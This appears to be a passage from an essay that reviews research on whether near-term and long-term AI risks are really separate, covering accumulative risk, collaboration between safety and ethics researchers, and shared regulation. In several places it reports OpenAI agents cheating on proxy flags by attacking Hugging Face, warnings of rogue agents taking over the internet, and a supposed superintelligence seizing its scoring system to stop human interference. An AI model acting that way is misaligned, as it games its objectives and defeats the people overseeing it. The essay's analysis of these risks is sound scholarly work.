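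Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the summer's incidents in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They looked for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers, many of whom saw the incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment. In November they announced a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

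They still think organisations will change more slowly than AI, and they now plan to test how close AI is to improving itself. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but think it lags far behind on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They will repeat the test regularly with better models, and if reviewers begin to accept the papers, Narayanan's "unless and until" will need reconsidering.

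## Is the line between near-term and long-term risk a real one?

Some measures, such as better computer security for hospitals, don't clearly belong to either side of the debate. Several scholars think the division between near-term and long-term risk is misleading, and they said so years before the current dispute.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought a more important divide was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Both presentists and futurists could want AI to benefit society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side needs the other, because today's policies and collaborations will affect how people handle more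 powerful AI later, and people who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the two labels to answer four different questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from existing AI or from much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** would society feel the effects soon or much later?
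- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

Each answer is a matter of degree. The table gives rough answers for four risks, and people could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Risk | AI required | When the effects come | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing | Now | Fairly high | Many individuals |
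| Lasting loss of privacy through face recognition | Existing | Over decades | Moderate | Whole societies |
| Biological attack planned with AI | Existing or slightly better | Possibly within years | Low | Perhaps millions of deaths |
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Much more advanced | Disputed: within years, or never | Low | Everyone |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit hiring software and superintelligence fairly well, but not face recognition or a biological attack. Face recognition already exists, yet it could change what people expect of privacy for generations. A biological attack could come soon, but it is as speculative as many "long-term" risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases, and concentrated their own work on the lasting effects of present or slightly better systems. Critics of the talk about superintelligence have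 long-term concerns too. For AlgorithmWatch, for example, one long-term problem is environmental damage from the energy used in the race to build general AI.

The labels can also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether it was yet important, or even possible, to do useful work on the danger.

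Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that the four questions are connected. For example, someone who wants to prevent the largest harms usually has to work on uncertain ones. The two clusters of concerns are therefore real, though many risks fall outside them.

### The dates have moved

In 2020, people still commonly described long-term issues as ones that would arise far in the future. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate covered the years to 2070. But in September 2026, Amodei warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

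The class-action hearing in Mobley's case against Workday is due in March 2027, and the European Union's strict rules for hiring software may not apply until December 2027. If Amodei is right, a "long-term" disaster could happen before the law has dealt with a "near-term" harm that people have complained about for years.

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars relied on the danger being far in the future. Only people who reject the new forecasts, as LeCun does, can still make that argument, though those who accept them can doubt that any particular remedy would work. The argument will become more persuasive again if several years pass without anything like what Amodei fears.

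### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the division in a different way. In most accounts, an existential catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking control. She calls this *decisive* risk and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

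She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. In shortened form:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda become so common that people stop trusting the news, officials and even messages from friends.
2. Criminals take over huge numbers of household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more.
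4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems make markets unstable.
5. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot.
6. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also fail.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

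This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, or any single AI system that could threaten humanity by itself. The harms in the first four steps could still matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shock as bad as the blackout has a 2% chance of happening in any year. If healthy societies permanently collapse after one such shock in 1,000, the chance of collapse over 50 years is about 0.1%. If weakened societies collapse after one in ten, the chance is almost 10%, even though the shock is no more likely.

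Researchers would need evidence for each step. They could test the first by checking whether trust has fallen more in places with many deepfakes than in similar places with few. They would also need to know whether societies are becoming worse at recovering. Some systems near a tipping point take longer to return to normal after small disturbances, so researchers could compare how long markets or power companies took to recover from similar shocks in different years. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of how the harms feed on one another, and to find reliable warning signs.

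The last step is the weakest, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But connections also help people recover. During the pandemic, laboratories shared the virus's genome within weeks, and several vaccines were in use within about a year. Her scenario could plausibly lead to a terrible decade, but there is much less reason to think the damage would be permanent.

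If she is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Richards and colleagues argued that prioritising extinction weakens work on known harms, but that focusing on known harms does not weaken work on extinction. Their argument needs a claim like hers, but hers supports it only for harms that weaken institutions. A wrongful arrest is an injustice to the person arrested even if it brings civilisation no closer to collapse.

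### One cause, from hospital software to superintelligence

Some present harms and some imagined catastrophes share a technical cause, the gap between a measurable target and what people want. The following examples run from a documented harm to the feared extreme:

1. **Hospital software.** The program that underrated Black patients' needs used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. It had no plans of its own, and the harm came from hospitals using its scores.
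2. **A video service.** Suppose a company rewards its recommendation system for viewing time, as a stand-in for enjoyment. The system tries out many videos and learns what keeps people watching, including things they later regret.
3. **OpenAI's agents.** The flags only stood in for hacking skill, so the agents looked for ways to cheat, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.
4. **A superintelligence.** It pursues a high score, and people might lower the score or change how they calculate it. It therefore takes control of the scoring system and stops people from interfering.

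Near-term and long-term risks may not be continuous, for two reasons. OpenAI's agents planned and the hospital program did not, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. For the long-term risk to occur, the superintelligence also has to resist people and be able to defeat them, whereas OpenAI's agents hardly tried to hide from people and stopped when staff shut down the tests.

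The remedies differ too. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer of the hospital program to change what the program predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%. A system that can plan might need more than a better target, because it could look for flaws in the new one as well.

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems that reproduce old inequalities. Both explanations apply even to the hospital program, because cost was the wrong objective and it reflected unequal spending on patients.

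### Are the researchers really divided?

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often people in the two fields work together. In 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. When they started from a safety researcher and followed links between co-authors, they reached an ethics researcher within five steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random.

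Other results in the same study make the gap look smaller. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, which happens in most sciences.

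#### What the papers discuss

AI ethics and AI safety researchers can work separately and still read one another's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the papers themselves. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. The model put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

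Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper about noisy images may leave out the ethics literature simply because it isn't relevant. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample, agreement was only modest at first and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgments.

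They did find that the two fields study many of the same things. Researchers in both want to understand how models reach their decisions, and worry about misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields overlap most directly in work on human values, where papers that bridge the two use safety methods, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address ethical questions, such as whose preferences should count.

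#### What counts as safety research

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covered 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that safety research dealt largely with practical problems in existing systems. The largest group concerned noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. But the search terms included "robust", which would bring in many papers about noisy data, and the review left out the online forums where people often discuss catastrophe. The search also ended in November 2023.

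Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems, and got very different results. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

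None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that this is partly because their definition counts most research on social bias as ethics. So they also looked at the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety issue.

Most of the safety papers concerned interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so their results don't support the idea that safety researchers think only about doomsday, either. The share across all safety research is probably higher, because much research on catastrophe appears outside these conferences.

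Safety research has also changed in response to its critics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it now includes more work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

#### The international report

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues group risks by how the harm comes about rather than by when, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes both fake sexual images and biological weapons, and malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller complain that international safety reports have largely neglected bias. This is a little unfair to the 2025 edition, which they cite and which had a section on bias.

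### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest treating the dispute as a problem in risk management. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could end its business. Sætra and Danaher chart AI risks by likelihood and impact, rating discrimination as very likely but less damaging and runaway AI as unlikely but extremely damaging. An organisation can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

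Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would refuse to use the chart. Gebru and Bender, for example, object to the politics of existential risk as well as to estimates of its size, and putting it on the chart might seem to legitimise it. Sætra and Danaher therefore want people to judge how serious a risk is separately from the political effect of discussing it. Even people who accept the chart will disagree about where to place each risk. Hubinger, for example, would hardly call extinction unlikely.

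People may not need to agree about the chart, however. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Two kinds of measure seem especially suitable for such an agreement.

**Incident reporting.** The European Union's AI Act counts deaths, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights as "serious incidents." An official who receives reports of all three could notice the same fault in a hospital and a power company. California's narrower SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk, so a hiring program that wrongly rejected 100,000 people would not normally count.

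New York City's law on hiring software requires outside auditors to compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of one group and 30% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.6. Investigators of rogue agents read transcripts instead, but both kinds of auditor need access to a company's records and enough independence to publish bad news. One law could give both groups that access and independence, although they would still need different skills.

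### Where the aims conflict

Silva and Oduro cite studies in which measures meant to make language models safer harmed speakers of African American English. This can happen when people labeling training examples mistake harmless phrases in the dialect for abuse, and a filter trained on those labels repeats the mistake. Suppose such a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 6% in African American English. If its developer makes it stricter to catch more requests for help with weapons, both rates might double, and the gap would grow from four percentage points to eight. Better training examples could narrow the gap without weakening the filter. Without them, the developer has to choose between stricter blocking and fairer treatment.

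Monitoring raises a similar problem. A company that wants to catch people planning attacks with its chatbot may have to scan everyone's conversations, including those about illness or an abusive partner. This helps protect the public against misuse but adds to surveillance, one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Monitoring agents inside a company's own tests is much easier to defend because it doesn't expose customers' private lives.

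Even if one audit law covers both near-term and long-term risks, the regulator still has to choose whom to hire. A regulator who can afford 20 inspectors has to decide how many should know employment law and how many should be able to investigate rogue AI agents. If a serious loss of control is possible within a year, there is a strong case for hiring the agent specialists first. If it is decades away, there is a better case for starting with the employment law specialists, who can protect job applicants.
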